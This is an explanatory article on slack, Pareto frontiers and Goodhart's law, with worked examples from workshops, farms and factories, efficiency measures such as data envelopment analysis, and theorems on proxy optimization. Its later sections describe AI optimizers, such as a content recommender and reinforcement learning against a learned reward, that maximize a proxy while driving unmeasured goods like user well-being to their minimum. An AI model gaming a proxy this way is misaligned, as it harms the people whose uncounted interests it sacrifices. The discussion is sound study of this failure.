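# Slack and the Pareto frontier: when optimizing some goods costs the others

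## Feasible sets, Pareto frontiers and slack

A factory, a hospital or a living organism produces several things of value at once. When it is wasteful enough, one change can improve several of them together, but when it runs close to its limits, more of one thing means less of another. Economists and engineers describe this difference with the *Pareto frontier*, named after the Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto. The frontier is the set of attainable combinations of goods in which no good can rise unless another falls. *Slack* is the distance between a system and that frontier. It matters most when somebody pushes hard to increase the goods that are easy to count, because the gains may come from cutting waste or from sacrificing goods that nobody counts. Writers on management, economics and AI safety disagree about which is more common.

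### A workshop with 100 hours

A workshop has 100 hours of labour a week, which it can spend on finished products or on machine upkeep. One unit of either takes one hour. The owner wants both but counts only products, so products are the *measured good* and upkeep is the *omitted good*. The *feasible set* contains every combination of goods that the system could produce with its resources and technology. Here, with *p* for products and *m* for upkeep, that is every pair with *p* + *m* ≤ 100 and neither number below zero. On a graph this set is a triangle, and its sloping edge, *p* + *m* = 100, is the frontier. Economists call that edge the production-possibility frontier when the goods are outputs, as they are here.

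Suppose the workshop loses 20 hours a week to waiting for parts and produces 40 products and 40 units of upkeep. If it used the lost hours, it could raise both to 50, or raise either one to 60 while keeping the other at 40. But it could also leave those hours idle and make 60 products by cutting upkeep to 20, so having slack doesn't guarantee that an increase in one good will leave the other intact.

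At 50 and 50, the workshop can make a fifty-first product only by taking an hour from upkeep. This is a *binding tradeoff*, a conflict between goods that no available change can avoid, because the system is on the frontier. The same holds at 60 and 40, and even at 100 and 0, where the workshop never services its machines, so being on the frontier rules out waste but doesn't guarantee anything else.

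The frontier depends on technology. If a new machine halves the time needed for one of the products, making 50 of each takes only 75 hours, which leaves 25 hours of slack where there was none. The frontier also depends on which goods are counted. If the staff spent those 20 "lost" hours resting, and they value rest, then the workshop was already on the frontier for three goods, and moving to 50 and 50 reduced their rest. Anyone who claims to have found slack therefore has to show that the missing output was not given up for some unrecorded good.

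### Proxies, pressure and Goodhart's law

The owner's tally is a *proxy*, a simpler objective that someone pursues in place of everything they value. Neth's forthcoming paper *Against proxy* gives a familiar example from academia, where people care about good research but count citations. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) formalize this in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*. A regulator has a goal *G* that assigns a value to every state of a system, but knows too little to act on *G* and acts on a metric *M* instead. In their simplest model, the regulator picks a threshold *c* and permits only the states where *M* is at least *c*.

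*Optimization pressure* is how far a process pushes its objective towards the highest attainable value, and raising *c* is one way to increase it. In the workshop, a quota of 45 products leaves room for up to 55 units of upkeep, while a quota of 95 leaves room for at most 5, even if the staff want to do more.

In reinforcement learning, a program uses trial and error and a numerical reward to improve its *policy*, the rule by which it chooses actions. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) treats the search for the best policy as a geometry problem. Each policy corresponds to a point that records how much the program visits each situation and takes each action there. These points form a convex polytope, a flat-faced solid in many dimensions, and the expected reward is a linear function on it. Finding the best policy therefore means going as far as possible in one direction inside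 the solid, much as the owner heads for the "products" corner of the triangle. The reward sets the direction, so a proxy reward and the true reward correspond to two directions in the same solid.

*Goodhart's law* is commonly worded as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975, about British monetary policy, that an observed statistical regularity tends to collapse once people try to use it for control. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, in which further optimizing the measure does not help the goal, from a strong form, in which it harms the goal.

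The workshop example can illustrate the strong form if we define *true utility*, the value of a state when every good counts, as products times upkeep, so that neither good is worth anything without the other. The owner makes more products, using idle hours first.

| Products | Upkeep | Idle hours | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 40 | 20 | 1,600 |
| 50 | 40 | 10 | 2,000 |
| 60 | 40 | 0 | 2,400 |
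| 70 | 30 | 0 | 2,100 |
| 80 | 20 | 0 | 1,600 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An owner with records from only the first three rows would conclude that more products always means more value. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of problems in the theory of artificial agents, makes the general point that a proxy may show no sign of breaking down under weak optimization, then fail once the optimization is strong enough to enter a different domain.

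Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four mechanisms behind such failures. Selecting on a noisy metric also selects for the noise (regressional). The relationship between metric and goal may no longer hold at extreme values of the metric (extremal). The regulator's intervention can break the causal link between metric and goal (causal), and other agents with other aims can game the metric (adversarial). Running out of slack fits best under the extremal mechanism, as the variety they call a change in regime. The tally and the goal rise together up to 60 products, after which each additional product takes an hour away from upkeep.

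### Do real systems start on the frontier?

The workshop's 20 idle hours are an assumption of the example. The researcher John Wentworth argues in the LessWrong forum post *Constructing Goodhart* that real systems usually have no such slack.

His post answers a question from Garrabrant, *How does gradient descent interact with Goodhart*, about gradient descent, the step-by-step method of improvement that trains most modern AI systems. In the replies John Maxwell pointed out that if a proxy is the thing one wants plus unrelated noise of roughly constant size, one should still maximize it. The highest scores will tend to be points where the noise and the target are both high. Wentworth agreed and drew the consequence that noise alone does not produce the effect he was after, in which optimizing the proxy leaves one worse off than not optimizing at all. (El-Mhamdi and Hoang later showed how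 far this reassurance depends on the noise. If very large discrepancies between measure and goal are common enough, maximizing the measure can be counterproductive.)

Wentworth looked for the missing ingredient in an old story about Soviet nail factories. Planners judged the factories on the number of nails, so the factories made huge numbers of tiny, useless ones. In his simplified version, the economic value of the output depends on the number, size and strength of the nails. The number of machines affects value only through the number of nails, so the nail count is a good proxy for deciding how many machines to order. It is not a safe proxy for choosing a mould, because a smaller mould makes more nails but also makes them smaller. In general, a proxy is safe if every causal path from inputs to value runs through it. It can fail when the inputs also affect value through other variables.

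A Goodhart effect is possible but not inevitable. Suppose somebody sets the nail factory up at random, so the mould is as likely to be too big as too small. If the nails are too big to be useful, shrinking the mould improves both their number and their size. From a random starting point, a change that raises the proxy is as likely to help the other goods as to hurt them, so no Goodhart effect appears, at least at first.

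The rest of Wentworth's argument depends on the fact that real factories do not start at random. A business would call the number, size and strength of its nails key performance indicators. If a change obviously improves one of them and harms none, everybody agrees to it and it happens quickly. The remaining changes improve one indicator but harm another, so the sales and quality departments argue over them until they settle on some compromise, probably not a very good one. A factory with this history has already made the improvements that harm nothing, so any further increase in the number of nails must make something else worse. Wentworth calls such a factory "Pareto-optimal", which does not imply that it is well run.

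Wentworth does not claim that the harm is immediate. A factory with a culture of needless perfectionism may be making far too few nails, and a push for numbers would help. In the workshop example, 30 products and 70 units of upkeep is on the frontier, and moving from there to 50 and 50 raises true utility from 2,100 to 2,500. The harm comes when the push continues past the best point. Wentworth overstates one step when he writes that optimizing a proxy from a Pareto optimum will definitely harm all the other objectives. With three or more goods, it is guaranteed to harm only at least one of the others; making more nails could reduce their strength without affecting their size.

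The comments under the post contain a cleaner version of the idea. A commenter named Miguel proposed choosing two numbers, *x* and *y*, to maximize their sum, subject to *x*² + *y*² = 2. The best choice is *x* = *y* = 1, for a sum of 2. If *y* is hard to measure and one maximizes only *x*, the result is *x* = √2 and *y* = 0, for a sum of about 1.41. A reply improved the example by also allowing every point inside the circle. In the interior, raising *x* while holding *y* fixed always raises the sum, so *x* looks like an excellent proxy. At the boundary, raising *x* further means lowering *y*. A later comment added that the example needs the interior, since without it nobody would have had a reason to trust *x*.

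The circle also differs from the workshop's straight edge in that equal increases in the measured good, *x*, reduce *y* by larger and larger amounts along the frontier. Near *x* = 1, a small increase in *x* reduces *y* by about the same amount. The last increase, from *x* = 1.4 to its maximum of about 1.414, reduces *y* from 0.2 to 0.

The kind of failure depends on the starting point. Maximizing *x* from *x* = *y* = 1 leaves someone worse off than before. Someone who starts well inside the frontier, at *x* = 0 and *y* = 0.5, ends up far better off than before, but worse off than if they had stopped sooner.

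### The case for slack

Wentworth's whole argument depends on the premise that people take improvements that require no tradeoff. He relies on what he calls the generalized efficient markets principle, which he explains in another post, *Being the (Pareto) Best in the World*. For example, nobody finds a $100 bill on the floor of Grand Central Station at rush hour, because somebody else has already picked it up.

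In the same post, however, Wentworth writes mostly about unexploited opportunities to combine personal skills. With 100 specialties, only 100 people can be the best at one, but there are about 10,000 pairs of specialties, a million triples and roughly 10<sup>30</sup> combinations of any size, far too many for people to have tried them all. If this holds for skills, it plausibly also holds for the settings of a factory, where an improvement nobody has made may require changing purchasing, layout and training together.

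Others deny the premise. *The world is full of wasted motion*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that people's standard ways of doing things are much better than nothing but "nowhere near optimal", because people get stuck in local optima, positions that no small change improves. Economists have long studied firms that leave large gains untaken. Nicholas Decker's essay *Why do firms choose to be inefficient* traces this literature to Harvey Leibenstein's 1966 article on "X-inefficiency".

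The best-known statement of this idea in management comes from Michael Porter of Harvard Business School, in *What is Strategy?* (Porter, 1996). He defines the "productivity frontier" as the most value a company can deliver at a given cost with the best technology, skills and methods available. He argues that many Western manufacturers in the 1980s were so far inside this frontier that Japanese rivals could beat them on both cost and quality. Manufacturers had believed that fewer defects must mean higher costs, but those that adopted Japanese methods, such as rapid changeovers between products, found that poor operations had created the illusion of a tradeoff.

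Porter's account only partly supports the case for slack. As companies closed the gap, they could no longer win on both cost and quality indefinitely, and they found themselves in what he calls a trap of their own making. Meanwhile, new technology and methods kept moving the frontier outward. Porter offers a historical sketch and measures neither the gap nor its closing. But he describes slack at one date and much less of it later in the same industries, which suggests that there may be no single answer to whether real systems are on the frontier.

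The disagreement is also partly about what "available" means. Wentworth's premise covers improvements that are obvious to the people in charge. A factory that has run out of those may still be far inside its feasible set, and a more capable manager or machine would see ways to improve one good without sacrificing another where the present one sees only tradeoffs. The premise is weakest for omitted goods. The quality department will speak up for strength because strength is its indicator, but if upkeep is nobody's indicator, an improvement in upkeep that sacrifices nothing else can go unmade for years.

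### Three separate questions

It helps to split the dispute, because evidence on one part of it often passes for evidence on another.

The amount of slack has to be measured, and it can differ between a badly run industrial plant and an organism after millions of years of selection.

The amount of slack does not determine whether optimizing one good will harm the goods left out of the target. If an owner demands 60 products from the workshop at 40 and 40, the staff can deliver them by recovering the idle hours or by skipping half the upkeep, and the product count is the same either way. If waiting for parts is hard to fix and upkeep is easy to skip, upkeep will suffer even in a workshop with plenty of slack. But a manager who fixes the deliveries may free hours for both production and upkeep.

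Papers differ on whether stronger optimization exhausts the slack. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), a paper on general-purpose AI, argues that when a proxy leaves out features that matter, optimization will give up arbitrarily large amounts of them for arbitrarily small gains in the proxy, as at the far end of the circle, and that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) holds that stronger optimization does not always reduce performance on the real target, and that the outcome depends on the measure, the feasible choices and the environment. A strong optimizer may also find new methods that push the frontier outward, in which case slack can reappear as fast as the optimizer uses it up.

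## Why waste harms many goods at once, and how it is measured

When a farm loses working days to broken machinery, it has fewer days for the harvest and for its hedges, drains and barns. In 1986 the biologists Arie van Noordwijk and Gerdien de Jong published a small model of this situation in animals, which must divide the food they find between uses such as survival and reproduction. Biologists call it the Y model because a single stream of resources splits into two branches. It applies to any system that divides one supply of resources among several goods.

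### One pool of resources, two goods

Let *A* be a system's effective resources, meaning what it has left after waste. It gives a share *s* to good *x* and the rest to good *y*, so

*x* = *sA* and *y* = (1 − *s*)*A*.

For the farm, *x* could be the days spent on the harvest, *y* the days spent on the hedges, and *A* the days not lost to waste. If *A* is 10, then *x* + *y* = 10, and each extra day on the harvest leaves one day fewer for the hedges. If waste lowers *A* from 10 to 8 and the farm still splits its time evenly, both goods fall from 5 days to 4.

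Suppose now that someone compares many farms, which differ both in *A* and in *s*. Whether farms with good harvests also tend to have good hedges depends on the covariance of *x* and *y*, which is positive when high values of the two tend to occur together. Let *A* and *s* vary independently, and let *m* be the mean of *s*. The covariance is the mean of the product minus the product of the means:

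Cov(*x*, *y*) = E[*s*(1 − *s*)] E[*A*²] − *m*(1 − *m*) (E[*A*])².

Because E[*s*²] = *m*² + Var(*s*), the factor E[*s*(1 − *s*)] equals *m*(1 − *m*) − Var(*s*). Substituting this, and using E[*A*²] − (E[*A*])² = Var(*A*), gives

Cov(*x*, *y*) = *m*(1 − *m*) Var(*A*) − Var(*s*) E[*A*²].

Differences in resources make the goods rise and fall together across farms, while differences in shares make them move in opposite directions. The table shows two cases, both with *m* = 0.5 and a mean *A* of 10.

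| Farms differ mainly in | Standard deviation of *A* | Standard deviation of *s* | Covariance | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waste | 3 | 0.05 | about +2.0 | +0.78 |
| Priorities | 0.5 | 0.1 | about −0.94 | −0.88 |

In the top row the sum is 0.25 × 9 − 0.0025 × 109, and in the bottom row it is 0.25 × 0.25 − 0.01 × 100.25. In both rows, any farm that raises *s* without raising *A* loses a day of hedging for every day it adds to the harvest. An observer who saw only the farms in the top row would find that the best harvests go with the best hedges, and might wrongly conclude that a farm can push for harvest without harming its hedges.

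Biologists have used the model to explain why the tradeoffs they expect often don't appear in data. *A shared mechanism of defense against predators and parasites* applies it to prey that face both threats, and concludes that a tradeoff between the defences appears across individuals only when allocation varies more than acquisition. In the formula, if *s* has a standard deviation of 0.1, the covariance changes sign when the standard deviation of *A* reaches about 2.04, a fifth of its mean. *Intraspecific Variation in Parental Care May Reflect Variation in Parental Quality* reports that studies of animals often find little sign of the tradeoffs that theory predicts, and similar masking may be why.

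The independence of *A* and *s* is a strong assumption. A manager told to raise output may repair the machinery and also move people off the hedges, which raises both *A* and *s*. The farms with the least waste could then have the worst hedges, so a negative correlation doesn't rule out waste, and a positive one doesn't rule out tradeoffs.

### Where the freed resources go

As in the workshop, slack permits a joint gain but does not guarantee one. Suppose the farm has been splitting its time evenly between the harvest and the hedges, and repairing its machinery raises *A* from 8 back to 10. The hedges gain as long as they keep more than 40% of the time. In general, *y* gains from a repair only if its share shrinks by a smaller factor than the pool grows. A landlord who counts only the harvest and has full control of *s* will set it to 1, leaving no time for the hedges, whether *A* is 8 or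 10.

*y* will get part of what the repair frees if the people in charge value *y*, or if custom or a rule fixes its share. An optimizer that doesn't value *y* will still improve it in two cases.

One reason that removing waste can improve two goods at once is that the same fault was harming both directly. A leaking slurry tank wastes fertilizer and poisons the stream, so a farmer who mends it to save fertilizer also helps the fish. The benefit to the stream is a side effect of the repair and takes no extra time. It may not last, though, because a farmer who later finds it profitable to spread more slurry near the water has no reason of his own to hold back.

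The other is that *y* helps to produce *x*. Suppose the farmer has drains instead of hedges, and the harvest depends on both field work *h* and drainage work *d* as *x* = √(*hd*), with *h* + *d* = *A*. The largest harvest comes from an even split, so when *A* rises from 8 to 10 days, the farmer raises *d* from 4 to 5, even if he cares only about grain. If the drains also protect a village downstream from floods, the village may want 7 days of drainage, but the farmer won't do more than 5 for the sake of his harvest.

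### Farrell's index and best practice

Measuring slack requires comparing what a unit produces with what it uses, because *A* can differ for reasons other than waste. A farm, for example, can have more effective resources because it is bigger. The standard method comes from the economist Michael Farrell's 1957 paper on productive efficiency.

*Farrell Revisited* (Førsund, Kittelsen and Krivonozhko, 2007) sets out Farrell's method in modern terms. In the simplest case there is one output, and doubling every input doubles the output. Each producer is a point on a graph of how much of each input it uses per unit of output. Farrell connected the best performers, the points nearest the origin, with straight segments to form a boundary. For a producer at point P, he drew a line from the origin O to P and marked the point Q where it crosses the boundary. The technical efficiency of P is the ratio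 OQ/OP, the share of its inputs it would need to produce the same output using best practice.

Four invented farms show how this works. Each makes one tonne of grain.

| Farm | Land used | Labour used |
|---|---|---|
| North | 1 | 3 |
| South | 3 | 1 |
| East | 4 | 4 |
| West | 1 | 5 |

North and South lie on the boundary. Together, each running at half scale, they would make one tonne from 2 units of land and 2 of labour. East uses twice as much of each input to make one tonne, so its technical efficiency is 0.5. At full scale, North and South together would use the same inputs as East but make two tonnes, which also gives East an efficiency of 0.5. Measuring efficiency by inputs or by output always gives the same result when output grows in proportion to inputs.

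Farrell also defined price efficiency, which concerns the choice of inputs. If land costs 1 a unit and labour 3, the half-and-half blend costs 8 a tonne, but South makes a tonne for 6, so the price efficiency of East's input mix is 6/8, or 0.75. Multiplying this by East's technical efficiency gives an overall efficiency of 0.375, which matches the fact that East spends 16 where 6 would do. A unit with a high technical score may still use an expensive mix of inputs. At these prices, North is technically perfect but spends 10 a tonne, while a farm using 3.5 units of land and 1.2 of labour would score only about 0.85 but spend 7.1. The textbook chapter *Efficiency Measures* compares this to running, where a moderate speed in the right direction may beat full speed off course. Farrell's price efficiency cannot be used to find the right direction for goods that have no price, such as the hedges.

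*The Tale of Two Research Communities* (Førsund and Sarafoglou, 2003) reports that Farrell used state-level data on American agriculture, with one output and four inputs. It also reports that he started from an engineering view of what the technology could achieve in principle, but ended by recommending the best performance actually observed as the benchmark, a choice that matters for everything built on his index.

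### Data envelopment analysis

With several outputs as well as several inputs, drawing the boundary by hand is hopeless. In the published discussion of Farrell's paper, A. J. Hoffman suggested linear programming, the then new technique for maximizing a linear quantity under linear constraints. The version that most people now use comes from Charnes, Cooper and Rhodes (1978), in *Measuring the efficiency of decision making units*, and goes by the name data envelopment analysis. (Førsund and Sarafoglou point out that the agricultural economist Boles had written down the same programme in a working paper of 1971.)

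Charnes and colleagues had public programmes in mind, where outputs have no market price. Their example is a set of schools that produce arithmetic scores, attitudes as psychological tests record them, and physical skills such as treading water. To rate a school one would like to divide the value of its outputs by the cost of its inputs, but nobody knows how many points of arithmetic a minute of treading water is worth. Their solution is to let the data choose the weights, separately for each unit and as favourably to it as possible. For unit 0, with outputs *y*<sub>r0</sub> and inputs *x*<sub>i0</sub>, the programme picks non-negative weights *u*<sub>r</sub> and *v*<sub>i</sub> to maximize

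(Σ *u*<sub>r</sub>*y*<sub>r0</sub>) / (Σ *v*<sub>i</sub>*x*<sub>i0</sub>),

on the condition that with the same weights no unit in the sample scores above 1. If a unit falls short of 1 even with the weights that suit it best, no other weights will bring it there.

A ratio is not linear, but multiplying every weight by the same number leaves it unchanged, so one can fix the unit's weighted output at 1 and look for the smallest weighted input. For East, the best weights are 0.25 on land and 0.25 on labour. North and South then have a weighted input of 1, East has 2, and East's score is 1/2, the same as Farrell's. Every linear programme also has a dual, a second programme with the same optimal value. Here that value is the largest factor by which a combination of observed farms could multiply East's output without using more than East's inputs, which is the factor of 2 found above.

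West shows a weakness in the score. If labour gets a weight of zero and land a weight of 1, West scores the same as North, 1, although North makes the same tonne with 2 units less labour. Charnes and colleagues therefore add a second condition for efficiency. The programme's slack variables, which record any input a unit could still save and any output it could still add, must all be zero. West fails this condition because it could use 2 units less labour. Charnes and colleagues note that the score and the slack variables together give the conditions for Pareto efficiency, extended to production.

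### Separating inefficiency from luck

Data envelopment analysis treats a unit's whole distance from the boundary as inefficiency, so a farmer's losses from hail count the same as losses from laziness. Because the best performers set the boundary, one lucky farm or one typing error can also move it for everyone.

*Formulation and Estimation of Stochastic Frontier Production Function Models* (Aigner, Lovell and Schmidt, 1977) illustrates this sensitivity with the economist Peter Timmer's earlier estimates for American agriculture. Timmer used linear programming to fit a frontier, first to all his observations and then to 98% of them. The estimated increase in output from 1% more labour fell from about 0.60% to 0.33%.

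Their alternative, stochastic frontier analysis, gives each unit two separate disturbances. In logarithms the model reads

output = frontier + *v* − *u*.

The noise term *v* represents weather, luck, machine performance and measurement error. It follows a normal distribution and can be positive or negative. The inefficiency term *u* is never negative, because mismanagement can only pull a unit below its frontier. Efficiency is then output relative to the frontier after noise has shifted it. A farmer who loses his crop to a drought would count as inefficient under the older methods, but this measure treats the loss as bad luck.

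Nobody observes *v* and *u* separately, so the method infers the split from the shape of their combined distribution. Pure noise produces as many surprisingly good results as surprisingly bad ones. Inefficiency adds a tail on the bad side only, so the more lopsided the errors are, the more inefficiency the model estimates. The estimate depends on this assumed asymmetry. If bad management were spread symmetrically around its average, the model would count it as noise.

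Aigner and colleagues tried the method on two data sets and found almost no inefficiency. In the American primary metals industry in 1957–58, with one observation for each of 28 states, *u* accounted for less than 0.5% of the variance of the error, and average output was about 2% below the frontier. In agriculture, across 48 states from 1960 to 1965, *u* again accounted for about 0.5%.

These figures are weak evidence that the industries had no slack. In one version of the metals model, the standard error on the variance parameter of *u* was about twenty times the estimate itself, so the data could not rule out much more inefficiency. Each observation was also a statewide average, in which efficient and inefficient plants partly cancel out, and Aigner and colleagues left open whether the result would hold for single establishments. Their simulations also estimated the variance parameter inaccurately.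 With 100 artificial units, the estimates averaged 0.29 when the true value was 0.55, and 1.22 when it was 0.99.

A larger sample improves the estimate of average inefficiency, but not the estimate for a single unit. Schmidt and Sickles (1984), in *Production Frontiers and Panel Data*, explain that we can estimate a unit's total error more precisely as the number of units grows, but we remain uncertain how much of that error is inefficiency. Following the same farm for many years averages out good and bad weather but not poor soil, so a farm with poor soil will look badly managed every year.

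### False slack and hidden slack

Noise can look like slack even where there is none. If 100 farms have identical inputs and are all perfectly run, the weather might still make their harvests vary around 100 tonnes with a standard deviation of 10. The best of them will bring in about 125 tonnes. If that farm defines the frontier, the average farm scores about 0.80, and a researcher would report that farms could grow a quarter more grain with the same resources. Adding more farms increases this apparent slack, because the best harvest among 1,000 is about 132 tonnes, which lowers the average score to about 0.76. Errors in the records of factories and other plants have the same effect as weather.

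Unrecorded inputs are another source of false slack. If two farms use the same area and labour but one has better soil, the other will appear to waste some of what it uses. In a dissertation on frontier production functions, Barclay argues that the variation other researchers attribute to inefficiency comes from neglected fixed inputs (those a producer cannot change quickly, such as land or buildings) and from errors in lumping different inputs together. That is probably too sweeping, since some producers surely do run their farms badly, but the objection applies to any score based on a short list of inputs. Leaving out outputs, such as the workshop staff's rest, also creates false slack.

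Measured slack can also be too small. The encyclopedia entry *Production Frontier* compares the true frontier to the fastest time in which a human could run 100 metres, which no one knows, though anyone can tell faster runners from slower ones. If every farm in the region plants the same poor variety of wheat, the best of them will score 1 even though a better variety could double its harvest. Førsund and Sarafoglou describe Farrell's boundary as the most pessimistic possible, because it lies as close to the observed points as it can.

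Some fields have an outside standard for efficiency. Charnes and colleagues quote a definition from combustion engineering, the heat a device releases divided by the most its fuel could release. They contrast this with the "relative efficiency" they can offer for schools, where no such maximum is known. The difference matters for the dispute over whether real systems have slack. A relative efficiency below 1, if noise and missing inputs don't explain it, points to improvements that others have already made. A score of 1 shows only that a unit matches its best peers. This is compatible with John Wentworth's claim that organizations quickly make the obvious improvements, but also with large gains that no one in the sample has found.

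### More goods, fewer visible failures

The number of goods measured affects apparent slack even when the data contain no errors. A unit is undominated if no other unit beats it on every good. Suppose that 1,000 units score at random on each good, independently of their other scores. With one good, only the top unit is undominated. With two, if the units are ranked from best to worst on the first good, the unit in place *k* is undominated only if it has the highest score on the second good among the top *k*, which has a probability of 1/*k*. The expected number of undominated units is therefore 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/1000, or about 7.5.

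Ilienko and Jin (2026), in *Pareto points in growing dimensions*, calculate the expected number of undominated units for any number of goods by averaging over all the positions a unit might have. If scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the chance that a given rival beats a unit on every good is |*x*|, the product of the unit's shortfalls from 1 on each good. The chance that none of its *n* − 1 rivals does so is (1 − |*x*|)<sup>*n*−1</sup>. Integrating this over all positions and multiplying by *n* gives the expected number. The results for 1,000 units are as follows.

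| Number of goods | Undominated units out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 29 |
| 5 | 157 |
| 10 | 765 |
| 20 | 999 |

Ilienko and Jin also find that among *n* units, dominated ones almost disappear at about 2 log₂ *n* goods, which is 20 goods for a thousand units and only 40 for a million.

These units need not be near a real limit. In this example, the feasible set could be the whole cube, including the corner where every good is at its maximum. No tradeoff would then bind before that corner, yet with 20 goods nearly every unit would still appear to be on the frontier. Data envelopment analysis is somewhat stricter because it also compares each unit with blends of others, but it has the same bias. Adding an output can never lower a unit's score, because the analysis can always give that output a weight of zero.

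The exact numbers depend on whether the goods are independent. *Multivariate records based on dominance* (2010) studies points spread over a simplex, the many-dimensional version of the triangle that the workshop's 100 hours produced. The number of points that no earlier point dominates grows as a power of the sample size, much faster than for independent goods, where it grows as a power of the logarithm of the sample size. A similar calculation for two goods gives about 55 undominated points out of 1,000 in a triangle, against 7.5 in a square. More units therefore look efficient when the goods draw on the same budget. Large differences in waste have the opposite effect, because units that do well on one good then tend to do well on the others, and a few of them dominate most of the rest.

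Adding missing goods to the list removes one source of false slack, but each addition also makes a wasteful unit more likely to be unbeaten on at least one good.

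## When optimizing some goods must harm the others

Pushing a measured good as far as it will go uses up all of a system's slack, however much it had at the start. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) shows that, under fairly general conditions, the goods left out of the measure will by then have fallen to the lowest level they can reach. Whether this leaves people worse off than before depends partly on how much slack there was.

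### A model with omitted goods

In the model, a human cares about *L* goods, which Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call attributes, and a robot, which stands for any optimizer, changes the world on the human's behalf. A state of the world *s* is a list of *L* numbers, one for each good. True utility *U*(*s*) rises whenever one good rises and the others stay the same. The constraint *C*(*s*) ≤ 0 represents limited resources, and *C* also rises with every good, because every good uses resources. Each good *i* has a lowest possible value *b*<sub>i</sub>. Both *U* and *C* are continuous, so small changes in the goods change them only slightly.

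The human cannot write down all of *U*, so the robot gets a proxy that depends on only *J* of the goods, with *J* < *L*, and increases with each of them. The robot then moves through feasible states. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume almost nothing about its route, except that it eventually brings the proxy to its highest feasible value, or arbitrarily close. They call this complete optimization.

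Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a system that recommends content to users. The four goods are advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. True utility is the sum of the four amounts, and their squares may add up to no more than 100. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is extremely hard to measure, so the designers use a proxy that counts only revenue and engagement. If no good can go below zero, the best state has 5 of each, for a total of 20, while fully optimizing the proxy gives about 7.1 of each counted good and none of the others, for a total of about 14.1. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell simulated this from a start with plenty of diversity and well-being. True utility rose at first, levelled off and then quickly fell below its starting value. The same happened with every other pair of goods they tried as the proxy.

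### The exchange argument

Their Theorem 1 covers the general case. If complete optimization settles on a final state, every omitted good is at its lower bound there.

To see why, suppose the recommender has settled on a state in which diversity is still above its minimum. Lowering diversity slightly leaves the proxy unchanged, because the proxy does not count diversity, but it reduces *C* and so frees some resources. Since *C* is continuous, those resources can cover a small enough increase in advertising revenue. The new state is feasible and has a higher proxy value, so the recommender had not finished optimizing. Such an exchange is always possible until every omitted good is at its minimum.

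The argument assumes that cutting an omitted good always frees resources for the counted ones. This fails on the farm with drains, where drainage helps produce the harvest, so even a farmer who counts only grain has no reason to cut drainage below an even split. Theorem 1 applies to goods that compete with the counted ones, and whether a good does so has to be checked case by case.

Theorem 1 also does not show that anyone is harmed. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* gives an example with two goods and the constraint *x* + *y* ≤ 5. True utility is *x* + 2*y*, and the proxy counts only *y*. Complete optimization of the proxy ends at *x* = 0 and *y* = 5, which also maximizes true utility, because a unit of *y* adds twice as much utility as a unit of *x* and uses the same resources.

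### How far utility can fall

To show that pushing omitted goods to their minimum leads to a bad outcome, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell add a condition. For every level of true utility *u*, the set of states that satisfy the resource constraint and have utility of at least *u* must be compact, even without the lower bounds. This means that someone who keeps moving in any one direction must eventually run out of resources or drop below *u*.

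Theorem 2 states that this condition holds exactly when proxies of this kind can cause unlimited harm. For any level *u*, complete optimization will end up below *u*, provided that an omitted good can fall far enough.

Half of the proof reuses the exchange. The proxy is continuous and the set of feasible states with utility of at least *u* is compact, so some state in the set has the highest proxy value. Reducing an omitted good in that state and using the freed resources to increase a counted one raises the proxy above this maximum. The new state is still feasible but lies outside the set, so its utility must be below *u*. Complete optimization eventually raises the proxy above the maximum, and every state from then on has utility below *u*.

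Another example from Neth shows how bad the tradeoff can get. In it, *x* is happiness, *y* is beauty, and the constraint is 2<sup>*x*</sup> + 2<sup>*y*</sup> ≤ 20. True utility is *x* + *y*, but the proxy is *x* alone. Neth sets the minimum of *y* at 0, and the other rows extend his example.

| Lowest possible *y* | Final *x* | Final true utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.248 | 4.25 |
| −5 | 4.320 | −0.68 |
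| −10 | 4.322 | −5.68 |

*x* cannot exceed about 4.322, however low *y* goes. The robot gives up ten units of beauty for less than a tenth of a unit of happiness because beauty doesn't count toward the proxy.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell trace this to diminishing returns. They define the *sensitivity* of a good as the increase in utility from a little more of it, divided by the increase in *C*. This is roughly the value gained from another unit of resources. Under some technical assumptions, their compactness condition holds if each good's sensitivity falls towards zero as the good increases. In Neth's example, each additional unit of happiness takes twice as many resources as the one before. If the workshop owner valued only the sum of products and upkeep, an hour would be worth the same in either use, and moving hours between them would do no harm.

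Both theorems describe the outcome of complete optimization, not how fast optimization reaches it. They are compatible with a century of improvement before the decline, and also with harm from the first day. As Neth points out, deriving a rate requires further assumptions about the path optimization takes. The theorems don't apply to a manager who raises output by 5% and then stops, because he has not optimized completely.

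### Better or worse than doing nothing

One of Neth's two objections to the compactness condition is that it is too weak to explain ordinary failures. Theorem 2 guarantees harm only if some omitted good can fall far enough, which may not be possible in reality. If *y* cannot fall below 0, the outcome depends on where the optimizer starts. In the table, the optimizer cuts *y* only when it cannot raise *x* any other way.

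| Start (*x*, *y*) | Utility at the start | Utility on reaching the frontier | Utility at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 3) | 6 | 6.58 | 4.25 |
| (2, 2) | 4 | 6 | 4.25 |

True utility rises and then falls in both cases, a pattern that Neth compares to the one Gao and colleagues found when they optimized against a learned reward model. In this example, whether optimizing the proxy beats doing nothing depends on the initial slack. The start at (3, 3) already uses 16 of the 20 units of resources, so there is little to gain before the losses begin, and people end up worse off than if nobody had optimized anything. The start at (2, 2) uses only 8 units, and its early gains slightly outweigh the later losses. For starts with equal amounts of both goods, the break-even point is about 2.12 of each, which uses 8.7 units.

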